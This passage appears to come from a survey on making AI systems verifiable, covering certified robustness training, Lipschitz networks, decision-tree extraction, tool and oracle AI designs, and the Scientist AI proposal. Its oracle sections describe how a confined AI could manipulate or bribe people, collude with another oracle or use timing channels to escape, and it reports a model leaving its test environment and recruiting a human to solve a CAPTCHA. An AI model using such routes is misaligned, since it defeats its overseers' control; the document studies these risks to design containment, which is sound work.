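1. Take a training photograph and replace each colour value x with the range from x − ε to x + ε.
2. Propagate the ranges through the network. Each range has a midpoint and a half-width. A layer's weights act on the midpoints as usual, but a unit's half-width is the sum of the incoming half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. ReLU then applies to both ends of the range.
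3. At the output, take the lowest possible score of the correct label and subtract the highest possible score of each other label. This gives the guaranteed margins m₁, m₂ and so on.
4. Compute the loss log(1 + Σ e^(−mᵢ)), which is the usual training loss with guaranteed margins in place of actual ones.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce this loss.

Suppose the correct label scores 3, with bounds of 2 and 4, and the only other label scores 1, with bounds of −0.5 and 2.5. The actual margin is 2, so the ordinary loss is only 0.13. The guaranteed margin is the correct label's lower bound minus the other label's upper bound, or 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, which gives a worst-case loss of 0.97. Training on the worst-case loss therefore keeps changing the network, even though it already gives the right answer, until the guaranteed margin is well above zero.

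Because step 2 uses absolute values, half-widths add and never cancel. If the absolute weights into every unit sum to 2, the ranges can double at each layer and grow 128-fold over seven layers, even when the true output barely changes. The easiest way to reduce the loss is to shrink the weights and ignore any detail that a small change could alter, including details that help tell a cat from a dog. Training also discourages functions that depend on two units cancelling each other out, since interval bounds miss the cancellation. Both effects lead to networks that compute flatter, simpler functions.

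*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes methods that soften this pressure by starting from the ordinary loss and slowly increasing ε. Newer methods mix the worst-case loss with the loss on altered photographs found by an attack. The mixture can be lower than the true worst-case loss, but this does not weaken the guarantee, because an exact verifier checks the finished network separately.

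Training with bounds tighter than intervals gives worse results. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes this to the loss, which tighter bounds make less continuous and harder to minimise.

### What the theorems say is lost

In principle, requiring tight interval bounds sacrifices almost no expressive power. Baader and colleagues proved that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are within δ of the function's true range on every box of inputs in that region. Their construction cuts the function's height into thin slices and builds each slice from small bumps. It clips each slice's output so that the slice's overestimate cannot exceed its height, and at most four slices contribute to the total overestimate.

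*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to many other activation functions. So if an accurate and robust network exists, there is also an equally accurate one whose robustness a crude check can prove.

The theorem sets no useful limit on the size of that network. The bumps sit on a grid, and a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so splitting each value's range in two gives 2^3,072 cells. The theorem also does not imply that training would find the network.

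*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that interval bounds can fail on just three points. The points lie at −2, 0 and 2 on a line, with alternating labels. A network with one hidden layer can correctly label everything within a distance of 1 of each point, but no ReLU network of any shape lets interval bounds prove this for every distance below 1. With a single hidden layer, the bounds fail even at a fixed distance α below 1 if there are at least 2/α + 5 alternating points, which is nine points for α = 0.5.

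*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that the problem remains even with the triangle relaxation, the most precise method that bounds each ReLU separately. For example, a network can compute max(x, y) with one ReLU as y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y each lie between 0 and 1, the output is at most 1, but interval bounds give an upper limit of 2. The triangle relaxation bounds the ReLU from above by the straight line (x − y + 1)/2, which lowers the limit to 1.5. No finite ReLU network for max(x, y) lets the triangle relaxation find the exact output range on every box of inputs.

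The two sets of results are compatible because Baader and colleagues allow an error of δ and the impossibility results allow none. In the three-point example, the output must pass through zero halfway between two points. As the distance approaches 1, the true margin shrinks to zero, and any overestimate makes the proof fail. If the engineer fixes the distance at 0.99, some network has provable bounds. A specification with a margin therefore avoids the impossibility, but a smaller margin may require a much larger network.

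Multi-neuron relaxations, which bound several ReLUs together, recover some of the lost precision. A network with one hidden layer can represent any piecewise linear function of one variable in a form that these relaxations bound exactly. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that they are still inexact on some networks, even when they treat any fixed number of units and layers jointly. Adding a polynomial number of well-chosen ReLUs makes them exact without changing the network's function, but no such addition works for methods that treat each ReLU alone.

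The impossibility results also assume real numbers, but computers can represent only finitely many. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) shows that for any function rounded to machine numbers, some network has interval bounds that exactly match the rounded function's range. None of these theorems alone explains why certified networks are inaccurate in practice, because they concern which networks exist, not which ones training finds.

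### Networks whose output changes slowly

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For a classifier with this property, a robustness proof for a given input takes one run of the network and one division. The gap between the two highest scores is divided by √2 × L, and no change to the input with a Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) smaller than the result can alter the label.

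*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows why L must be small and known. On one photograph, an ordinary network had a gap of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 closed it. A network with L = 1 guaranteed that no change of length up to 0.24 could alter the label.

Engineers build such a network by making every layer 1-Lipschitz. The product of the layers' constants bounds the constant of the whole network, which is therefore at most 1. ReLU is already 1-Lipschitz. A weight matrix is 1-Lipschitz if it never lengthens a vector, and orthogonal matrices, which preserve length, are a common choice. Attention, the central operation of a transformer, has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of the best image networks.

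Designing a network to be Lipschitz can restrict what it computes more than the Lipschitz definition requires. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves a limit on the robustness of standard networks, which alternate weighted sums with a fixed activation function, when every input may change by up to ε at once. The limit holds for every non-constant Boolean function that depends only on how many of its inputs are 1.

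The "and" function shows how the limit arises. To keep the network 1-Lipschitz for this kind of change, the absolute weights into each unit must sum to at most 1. If all inputs start at 1 and each is switched to 0 separately, the changes in any first-layer unit's output add up to at most 1 over all d switches, and the same bound holds in later layers. Some switch must therefore change the final output by at most 1/d. That switch changes the correct answer, so the two outputs must lie on opposite sides of zero, and one of them is within 1/(2d) of it. With 784 inputs, as in a standard image of a handwritten digit with one input per pixel, the certified radius is at most 1/1,568.

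The function min(x₁, …, x_d) also computes "and", is 1-Lipschitz, and has a radius of 1/2 for any d. Standard networks can represent "and", but not with a useful guarantee. The paper's design, SortNet, sorts its inputs, which makes the minimum easy to compute.

Certificates of this kind also depend on a correct value of the Lipschitz constant L. A popular method of estimating L approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe an attack on one such certifier. It certified 98.42 per cent of test digits as robust, although altered digits within the supposedly safe distance fooled the network.

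### The price on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten categories. Unrestricted networks label more than 95 per cent of its test photographs correctly. A network's certified accuracy is the share of test photographs that it labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change to the photograph alters the label.

Melis and colleagues trained a seven-layer network with AD-CERT, which combines the interval loss with imitation of a "teacher" network. The teacher has the same architecture, but its developers trained it only to resist attacks, not to be easy to verify. The last row of the table shows a 1-Lipschitz network with 512 million parameters, which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built in *LipNeXt* and trained with extra, computer-generated images.

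| Allowed change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 in every colour value | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| 2/255 in every colour value | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 in every colour value | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 |
| 8/255 in every colour value | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| 8/255 in every colour value | SortNet | 54.84% | not given | 40.39% |
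| Euclidean length 36/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | not given | 81.7% |

The teachers' "about 0" is based on ten photographs each, and the verifier could not reach a result for any of them within 1,000 seconds. LipNeXt's better figures come from a different and mostly easier test. Changing all 3,072 colour values by 2/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length of about 111/255, far more than 36/255. At a length of 108/255, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 55.8 per cent.

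SortNet leads at 8/255 but not at 2/255, where its certified accuracy is 56.94 per cent, eight points below AD-CERT's. The published figures may be somewhat too high. Kaulen and colleagues found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images, and tuning on separate images gave worse results in every comparison they made.

### How much of the gap comes from the method

Nearly all of the loss comes from how training changes the network, and very little comes from the verifier. At 8/255, 36.69 per cent of AD-CERT's answers survive attack and the verifier proves 35.84 per cent robust, so at most 0.85 per cent are robust but unproven. Compared with its teacher, AD-CERT loses about 20 points of ordinary accuracy but only about 5 points of accuracy under attack.

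Much larger networks without proofs do far better under attack. Brau and colleagues report a record accuracy of 74 per cent, from a network trained on 300 million generated images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) developed the network and tested it at 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They predict that accuracy will level off near 90 per cent with further scaling. Human accuracy also levels off there, because some attacked photographs no longer look like what they are labelled as, so no method should be expected to recover roughly the last ten points.

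The other 34 points, between 74 and SortNet's 40.39, are harder to attribute to separate causes, because the networks differ in size and training data as well as in whether they have proofs. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that any two CIFAR-10 photographs with different labels differ by at least 0.21, or about 54/255, in some colour value. This is far enough apart that a function can label every photograph in the set correctly and stay constant within 8/255 of each one. The difficulty is learning a function from 50,000 examples that also works on new photographs.

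More training data improves certified accuracy. When Hu and colleagues added generated photographs to the training data of a LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters, its certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 rose from 73.2 to 79.2 per cent, and its ordinary accuracy rose too. Larger networks also help. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a version with two billion parameters reached 57.0 per cent ordinary accuracy and 41.2 per cent certified accuracy at the same radius.

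Interval training has not improved in this way at 8/255. Its certified accuracy was 32.04 per cent in 2018 and is now 35.84 per cent, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. This suggests to me that most of the gap at this radius comes from the method, since neither the photographs nor the existence theorems prevent higher accuracy.

### Extracting a decision tree

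Engineers can also train an ordinary network, copy its behaviour into a simpler model, and verify that model instead. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), copies a trained policy into a decision tree. Each internal node compares one input with a constant, and each leaf gives an action.

Fitting a tree to a record of the network's choices works badly, because the tree's small mistakes lead to situations the network never encountered. VIPER therefore lets the tree act, records what the network would have done in each situation, adds these answers to the data and fits a new tree. It also gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action could reduce future reward more, measured by the difference between the network's estimates of future reward for the best and worst actions. The tree can then use its limited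 number of nodes for the decisions that most affect reward.

A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes and assigns one action to each, so a verifier can combine each box with the equations of the environment. Bastani and colleagues obtained a tree that provably never loses a toy version of Pong, and another that provably keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. Both performed as well as the original networks.

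Both tasks have only a few inputs, such as positions and speeds. A large enough tree can represent any table of actions, but it needs many single-variable comparisons to approximate a condition as simple as x > y. A tree that tested single pixels would be very bad at recognising a cat. The proofs also hold only if the equations describe the environment correctly.

### Building logical laws into the network

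An output layer can exclude some errors without any verifier. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) describes a layer that gives zero probability to every output that breaks a stated rule. For example, if the task is to find a route across a map, the network can output only connected routes. The engineer must first compile the rule into a circuit, which can become exponentially large for complicated rules. The guarantee covers only the rule, so a network that misclassifies a lake as land may still output a connected route that crosses the lake.

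Nye's networks build the laws of logic into every layer but satisfy them exactly only in the limit as the sharpness β goes to infinity (see the opening section). Increasing β also raises Nye's Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the output can change. For a network with d layers, the bound is (β√2/4)^d, or about 305,000 at β = 10 and ten layers. The network may therefore become more sensitive to small input errors as its logic becomes more exact.

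### Shortening a proof by understanding the network

People can also write a short proof about a network if they understand how it does its task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's weights into an algorithm people can follow.

Researchers trained small transformers to output the largest number in a list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million lists, and running the network on all of them gives its exact accuracy. The network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can follow the same two steps by bounding how much attention the largest number receives, then showing that the remaining numbers cannot outweigh it. The computation this proof needs grows roughly with the cube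 of the number of possible values, however long the list is, while the number of lists grows exponentially with length.

The team compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy, but proofs based on a more faithful account of the mechanism gave better guarantees. The main obstacle was what they call structureless errors, the small differences between the real weights and the idealized algorithm. Checking each difference would make a proof long, so short proofs, like interval bounds, are based on the worst case, in which all the differences add up.

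Later work has moved to slightly harder tasks. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that combine two reorderings of five objects. Its proof ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. These tasks all have exact formulas for the right answer, and nobody has a comparably complete account of a large language model.

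Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, work in the opposite direction and use a verifier to check an explanation. Researchers often claim that a small part of a network, called a circuit, is responsible for some behaviour. Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the full network, feed both the same input, and use the verifier to check whether their outputs can differ by more than a set amount anywhere in a given region of inputs. Circuits that earlier methods found by sampling failed this test under even tiny changes to the input. The check makes explanations more trustworthy, but it doesn't make proofs easier to compute, because the verifier must still handle the whole network.

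Designers can avoid searching for a mechanism by choosing one in advance. A neural additive model computes a separate score for each input and adds the scores, so each input's effect is visible from the start. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to find the smallest set of inputs whose values guarantee a prediction. The method first bounds how far each input alone could push the total towards a different answer and sorts the inputs by that amount. A binary search over the sorted list then takes about ten verifier queries for 1,000 inputs, whereas a general network could need exponentially many.

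## Tool AI and oracle AI: limiting how a system can act

Tool AI and oracle AI limit how a system's results reach the world. Unlike restricted languages and specially trained networks, they don't limit what the system can compute. This is attractive for systems far too large for a verifier to handle, because an inspector can check which cables leave a computer without understanding the neural network running on it.

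### The definitions and three hard cases

An oracle AI is a system that can act only by answering questions. This definition restricts only the output channel, so an oracle may have any goals. A tool AI must not pursue goals in the world, whatever it displays, so its definition restricts what the computation selects for. A goal-directed agent that can only answer questions on a text screen is therefore an oracle but not a tool.

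Limits on a system's output channels are easier to check than limits on its goals. An inspector can confirm from the hardware that a system has only one output channel. A programmer can read the code of a hand-written planner to confirm that it has no goals. Nobody can yet read the weights of a large network in that way, so the claim that a trained network is a tool remains a hypothesis.

Google Maps is the standard example of a tool. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, describes how it scores possible routes by distance and traffic, displays the best one and lets the driver choose another. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, objects that so many drivers follow the directions that they change the traffic, and that Google presumably tests variants of the service on its users and keeps the ones that increase usage. Gwern calls the result a "secret agent".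 Both descriptions are correct, but they apply to different systems. The program that answers one query is a tool, but the larger system, which includes the company's tests and the drivers' responses, is not, because it selects what to display by its effect on people.

YouTube made this change deliberately. Its recommender used to predict which video a user would watch next. Its engineers replaced that with reinforcement learning, which credits each recommendation for what the user does afterwards, though users still see a list of videos.

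A chatbot that writes code is a tool if a person reads each program and decides whether to run it. If a script runs every program automatically and returns the results to the chatbot, the chatbot and script together are an agent, even though the model's weights haven't changed. The definitions therefore apply to the whole system, including any software or people that handle the model's output.

An answer can also do harm by persuading its reader. *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will, with 99.999 per cent certainty, soon die in terrible pain. In despair, the patient commits suicide. The suicide gets rid of the disease at no cost, and the prediction of an early death was accurate. The system is an oracle because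 it only gave an answer. One participant argues that it is not a tool, because a tool would choose its answer separately from how it presents that answer, and would not pick the wording for its effect.

### Karnofsky's argument for tools

Holden Karnofsky was running the charity evaluator GiveWell when he reviewed the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that wanted to design a superintelligent agent with goals that suit humanity. He thought such an agent had a more than 90 per cent chance of leading to disaster, however carefully its designers worked, because everything would depend on a theory they could not test first. His alternative rests on four premises.

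1. A planning program works in two steps. It calculates which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D, and then it does something with the result.
2. If the steps are separate in the code, programmers can replace "execute A" with "explain A, its likely consequences and the alternatives to the user". Almost all existing software allows this.
3. Neither step of the modified program is an instruction to maximise anything by means of the explanation, so there is no reason to expect the explanation to deceive.
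4. A very intelligent system in this mode would still be extremely useful, including for working out how to build safe agents.

Karnofsky also answered some likely objections. A tool that needs more data can recommend collecting it and leave the decision to a person. Programmers could have a tool improve itself for a set number of rounds and produce another tool. People who build agents anyway to gain power over rivals are already ignoring ordinary caution and would probably ignore a theory of safe goals too.

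Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied in June 2012. He disputed the first premise, arguing that no program can score every possible action on a hard problem, so a powerful planner must invent new methods. His example was Rubik's cube, where researchers took about 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in at most 20. A planner that improves on such work has to do original research and write new code, so a fixed scoring loop does not describe what happens inside it.

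He mainly disputed the second premise. A chess computer's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of continuations, and a person who receives a DNA sequence for a cancer drug cannot verify that the protein will fold as promised. The program therefore has to select a short explanation from many possible ones, using a criterion that somebody has to specify. If the criterion is how accurate the user's beliefs end up, the answer to the patient scores well, but if it is how pleased the user is with the outcome, the best answer may be one that leads the user to take drugs. The third premise fails once the program selects explanations by their effect on the reader.

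Yudkowsky also denied that tools are the normal form of software. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders far faster than anyone could approve them.

The reply shows that removing the "execute" instruction doesn't make a system safe by itself, but not that every useful explanation must be selected for its effect. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes a criterion that avoids such selection by scoring advice on the results it would have if the client followed it. Suppose plan A is worth 10 to anyone who follows it, but only 40 per cent of clients would. Plan B is worth 6 and comes with an alarming story that persuades 90 per cent. A system scored on overall results picks B, since 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 is more than 0.4 × 10 = 4. A system scored on results if the client follows the advice picks A, because A scores 10 and B scores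 6 with or without the alarming story.

This removes the reward for persuasion, but it can still reward a bad plan. Plan A still scores highest if it reaches its value of 10 by harming someone whose welfare the score doesn't count. The method also assumes that developers can make a system optimise only the conditional score, which raises the same problem of reading a trained network's goals.

### Oracles that may have goals

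*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) had already analysed the less optimistic case, in which the oracle has goals and people have to control it. Karnofsky complained that the paper took this for granted, but it is the safer assumption for a system whose goals nobody can inspect.

Even with perfect physical confinement, such an oracle can affect the world through its answers. It might pretend to be benevolent, offer bribes, make threats, or give correct answers whose side effects lead to its release. Armstrong and colleagues examined ways to contain an oracle and to shape its motivation. One of the stronger precautions is to reset the system after each question so that it cannot carry a plan from one answer to the next. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain dangerous.

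In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) model an oracle as a reward maximiser of unlimited intelligence and assume that at least one of its possible outputs, e, would persuade or trick people into releasing it. Release brings the highest possible reward, so an ordinary oracle outputs e. They propose two designs to prevent this. One changes the rewards so that e is no longer the best choice, and the other changes the list of outputs so that e is no longer available.

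### The counterfactual oracle

The counterfactual oracle earns reward only in episodes where nobody reads its answer. An episode runs as follows.

1. A person asks for a number F that the world will later reveal, such as a share price in three months.
2. The oracle outputs an answer, o.
3. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer, with a small probability such as 1 per cent.
4. If the draw is "erase", nobody ever reads o. An automatic system waits until F is known and pays a reward S(F, o), which is higher the closer o was.
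5. Otherwise, the oracle receives zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The score must be a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle maximises its expected score by reporting the expected value of F. The squared error, S(F, o) = −(F − o)², is one such rule. Writing E for the event of erasure, the expected reward is the probability of E multiplied by

−Var(F | E) − (𝔼[F | E] − o)².

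The oracle cannot change the first term, the variance of F, because nobody reads its answer in these episodes. The second term is largest when o = 𝔼[F | E]. The best answer is therefore an honest forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. The oracle gains nothing by outputting e, because the reward is already fixed at zero in every episode where a person could read it.

This proof applies to a reward maximiser and needs several assumptions. The oracle must have no output except the answer, maximise only the reward for the current episode, and have no influence over the random draw. With the squared error, the reward in every erased episode is zero or less, so an oracle that could prevent erasure would do so. The automatic grader must be impossible to manipulate, because it processes the answer. After an erasure, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question and read its answer, because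 the first oracle's best forecast would then take the second one's influence into account.

#### Predictions that make themselves true

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 imaginary companies, using a small network with one hidden layer of 128 units. If nobody reads the forecasts, the companies' profits are 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If investors read them, each company's profit becomes 70 per cent of what it would have been, plus 60 per cent of its forecast. A company that would have earned 6 and is forecast to earn 6 therefore earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

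The network's error on erased episodes fell to zero, while its average squared error on published forecasts levelled off at about 19 because, under the formula, each published forecast is too low by 30 per cent of the company's undisturbed profit. The experiment confirms that the design learns to predict undisturbed profit. It does not test resistance to manipulation, since a network this small cannot manipulate anyone.

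An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would behave differently. For the same company it would forecast 10.5, because publishing that forecast would make the outcome 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5, which is also 10.5. Only one forecast makes itself true in this example, but when several would, accuracy does not determine which one the oracle should give. If a forecast that a bank will fail leads depositors to withdraw their money, the bank fails, and if a favourable forecast reassures them, it survives. An oracle with goals could choose the forecast whose outcome best served those goals and still be perfectly accurate.

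The counterfactual oracle avoids this and is particularly useful for warnings. The pump's operator needs the forecast "The pressure will pass the limit at noon," even though the operator will then turn the pump down and make it false. An oracle scored on published forecasts cannot give an accurate warning in such a case.

The design is much less useful when the outcome depends on people acting on the answer. Asking whether a medical treatment will work yields useful information only if somebody still tests the treatment after an erasure and reports the result to the grader. Similarly, people must build the bridge or carry out the research plan without having read the oracle's answer. Feedback is also scarce. With an erasure rate of 1 per cent, the oracle learns from one question in a hundred, and the people asking never see its answer to that question.

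### The low-bandwidth oracle

People do read every answer from a low-bandwidth oracle, but the oracle can only pick from a short list. Its designers write a list L that contains no answer they think could lead to escape. The oracle chooses one, people act on it, and the oracle receives a reward when the outcome is known. If the list consists of companies and the question is which share price will rise most in the coming week, the reward can be

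R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the chosen company's rank that week. The best company earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

A choice among N answers carries at most log₂ N bits. For a list of 1,000 answers, that is about 10 bits, or less than two characters of text at seven bits per character. No single answer can contain a persuasive argument or a program, but the total grows with every question, and about a hundred answers could spell out a 140-character message.

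For this reason, the reward must be episodic, meaning that the oracle cares only about the present question. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous in combination. Using two oracles can create the same problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a question with 1,024 possible answers and designers who trust only messages of up to 5 bits, or 32 choices. The designers could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. This is safe if people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If people can judge only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous one, and both gain from the escape. An oracle must also have no hidden channel. If it can choose among 1,000 moments to reply, for example, it can send about 10 more bits through its timing.

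Limiting the number of bits restricts what an answer can contain, but not what happens when people act on it. An order to the pump is only 12 bits long, but the wrong one takes the pressure past the limit. The designers can prevent this by allowing only a list of orders that meet the pump's specification at the current reading. This guarantee comes from checking the list rather than from limiting the bits. Most questions have no such simple test, so people have to judge whether a list is safe.

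Because people read the oracle's answers, its predictions can again be self-fulfilling. If investors buy whichever share the oracle says will rise most, their buying can make even an unlikely pick correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer if the oracle gives no output is still the best after it answers. A question about next week's weather has this property, but one about a small company's share price may not.

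The design can handle some questions that have no precise definition of success. Suppose a funder wants to know which of several research projects is most promising. Each time it asks, the funder has to pay for a second project, chosen at random, as well as the oracle's choice. It then bases the oracle's reward on how much better the oracle's choice turned out. The design can't handle questions that need a long answer, such as a proof or a new drug, unless people can split them into parts and verify each part before asking for the next.

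### Why agents might win anyway

Even a safe oracle does little good if its owner replaces it with an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a short LessWrong post, argues that the tool may recommend the switch. A tool that looks for the best plan must consider all the resources its controller has, and the AI may be the most useful of them, so the best plan may be to let the AI act.

Gwern argues that competition pushes in the same direction, for two reasons. First, human checks limit speed. If a check takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed. If it takes a share h of the time, the maximum speedup is a factor of 1/h. Second, the check may stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, the human partner at first chose most of the moves and later picked among the program's suggestions.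 By Gwern's account, human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games from about 2007.

The other reason is that acting improves learning. Suppose a valve sticks at every reading above some unknown point between 0 and 4,095. If a system can choose which readings to test, it can halve the range each time and locate the point exactly in 12 tests. With random tests it will typically need about 6,100, because it has to wait for the readings on either side of the point to come up. Gwern's other examples include the Go program AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only after it played against itself.

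Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can do everything a tool can by choosing only to communicate. This holds for the best possible performance at a task, provided that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It doesn't address how much harm an average agent does in the process.

The learning argument is also weaker against oracles than it first appears. Gwern's examples of actions include a network choosing which part of its input to examine and how long to compute, and these choices need no contact with the outside world. Likewise, AlphaGo trained by playing against itself inside a computer. A developer can use all these methods in training and still limit the finished system to a single text screen. The developer does lose live experiments and feedback from users.

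### Drexler's services

Drexler expects people to get what they want from AI without general agents that pursue open-ended goals. In his model, advanced AI is a growing collection of services, each built for a bounded task, including the task of developing new services. Translation is his main example. A superhuman translator might need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology, but its task ends once it has translated the text. If developers optimise it for both quality and efficiency, they penalise any computation that does not improve the translation.

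This model allows agents as long as their tasks are bounded, so Drexler disagrees with Gwern less about agents than about how much authority people will hand over. He accepts that speed will force people to give up control of tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares. For strategic decisions, he argues, speed matters less and mistakes are more serious. He adds that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader can choose among them even when short of time.

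Drexler argues from incentives and offers no guarantee. He acknowledges that services could help people build dangerous agents or could combine to behave like one, and that competition for customers may reward appealing but harmful advice. He thinks somebody will probably build general agents unless others actively prevent it.

### What companies deployed in 2025 and 2026

Gwern's economic prediction has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that AI companies are making their models more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Even people who reject the book's warning about AI could accept this point. AWS now sells its gateway for agents that issue refunds, and agents wrote the proof for the xv6 kernel.

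The proof did not need human approval because a proof checker, which is more reliable, replaced it. There is no equivalent checker for refunds. The gateway can confirm that a refund is within the permitted amount, but not that the customer deserves it.

Karnofsky's two steps also survive as a setting in Claude Code, the programming agent. It has a mode in which it only writes a plan, and it normally asks before it changes a file or runs a command. Users can turn most of these questions off. Karnofsky was therefore right in his second premise about what programmers can do, and Gwern was right that users are likely to want the system to act with less supervision.

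The evidence for Drexler's view is mixed. Most of these agents work on a task a person sets and stop when it is done. In the xv6 project, the researchers made the strategic decisions themselves. But Drexler doubted that training a single system end to end on very different tasks would have a compelling advantage, and he expected broad abilities to come from many specialised parts that people could test separately. Developers instead built general language models, and the same network now translates, writes programs and plans. The limits of a task therefore come mostly from instructions and permissions, and the network can do much more than the task requires.

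Those boundaries have not always held. If Anyone Builds It recalls that OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and that another OpenAI model worked out how to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites. The second model only had to send messages to a human, which an oracle can also do. If Anyone Builds It also argues that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more driven. If that is right, a model that learned by acting may not count as a tool even when its owner allows it only to answer questions. This concern is one motive for the Scientist AI, a proposal to train predictors that have no goals.

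## Predictors without goals: the Scientist AI argument

The Scientist AI is a proposed oracle whose training is meant to keep it from acquiring goals. It would estimate the probability that a statement is true, and its training would not reward it for the effects of its answers. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio summed up the idea as "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety".

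### What agency consists of

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which comes in degrees. Affordances are the actions a system can take. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but completely paralysed, has none, however intelligent they are. Intelligence includes knowledge and reasoning.

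Like an ordinary oracle, the Scientist AI would have few affordances, but it would have no goals, whereas an ordinary oracle may have any. There would be no limit on the Scientist AI's intelligence.

Bengio and LawZero think current models can acquire unwanted goals in two ways. A model trained to imitate human text may also imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. Developers then reward the model for answers that people approve of, which favours answers that influence people. To avoid both problems, the Scientist AI learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it, and no reward depends on the effects of its answers.

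### Separating claims from facts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the Scientist AI design and gives a safety argument for it. Before training, a step called contextualisation turns every source into one of two kinds of record. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, with the date and place of publication. Most text becomes a communication act, such as "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward". This record is true, although the claim inside it is false.

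For each recorded claim, the predictor must also estimate how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose a supplier's brochure states that the pump's sensor never reads low. If this claim has a starting probability of 50 per cent, and suppliers print it 90 per cent of the time when it is true and 60 per cent of the time when it is false, Bayes' rule raises its probability to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60 per cent. A model that imitates brochures would repeat the claim. If a recorded test then shows the sensor reading low, the probability falls to zero.

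A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that might account for a record, and the predictor estimates the probability of each. This works best where the data include measurements. Where nearly all the data on a subject are things people said, the predictor has to learn from other subjects what "this is true" means. Bengio and colleagues assume it can do this, but say the assumption needs testing.

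### Training without rewards for consequences

The predictor, Q, answers queries of the form "how likely is y, given x?". Its target is the Bayesian posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

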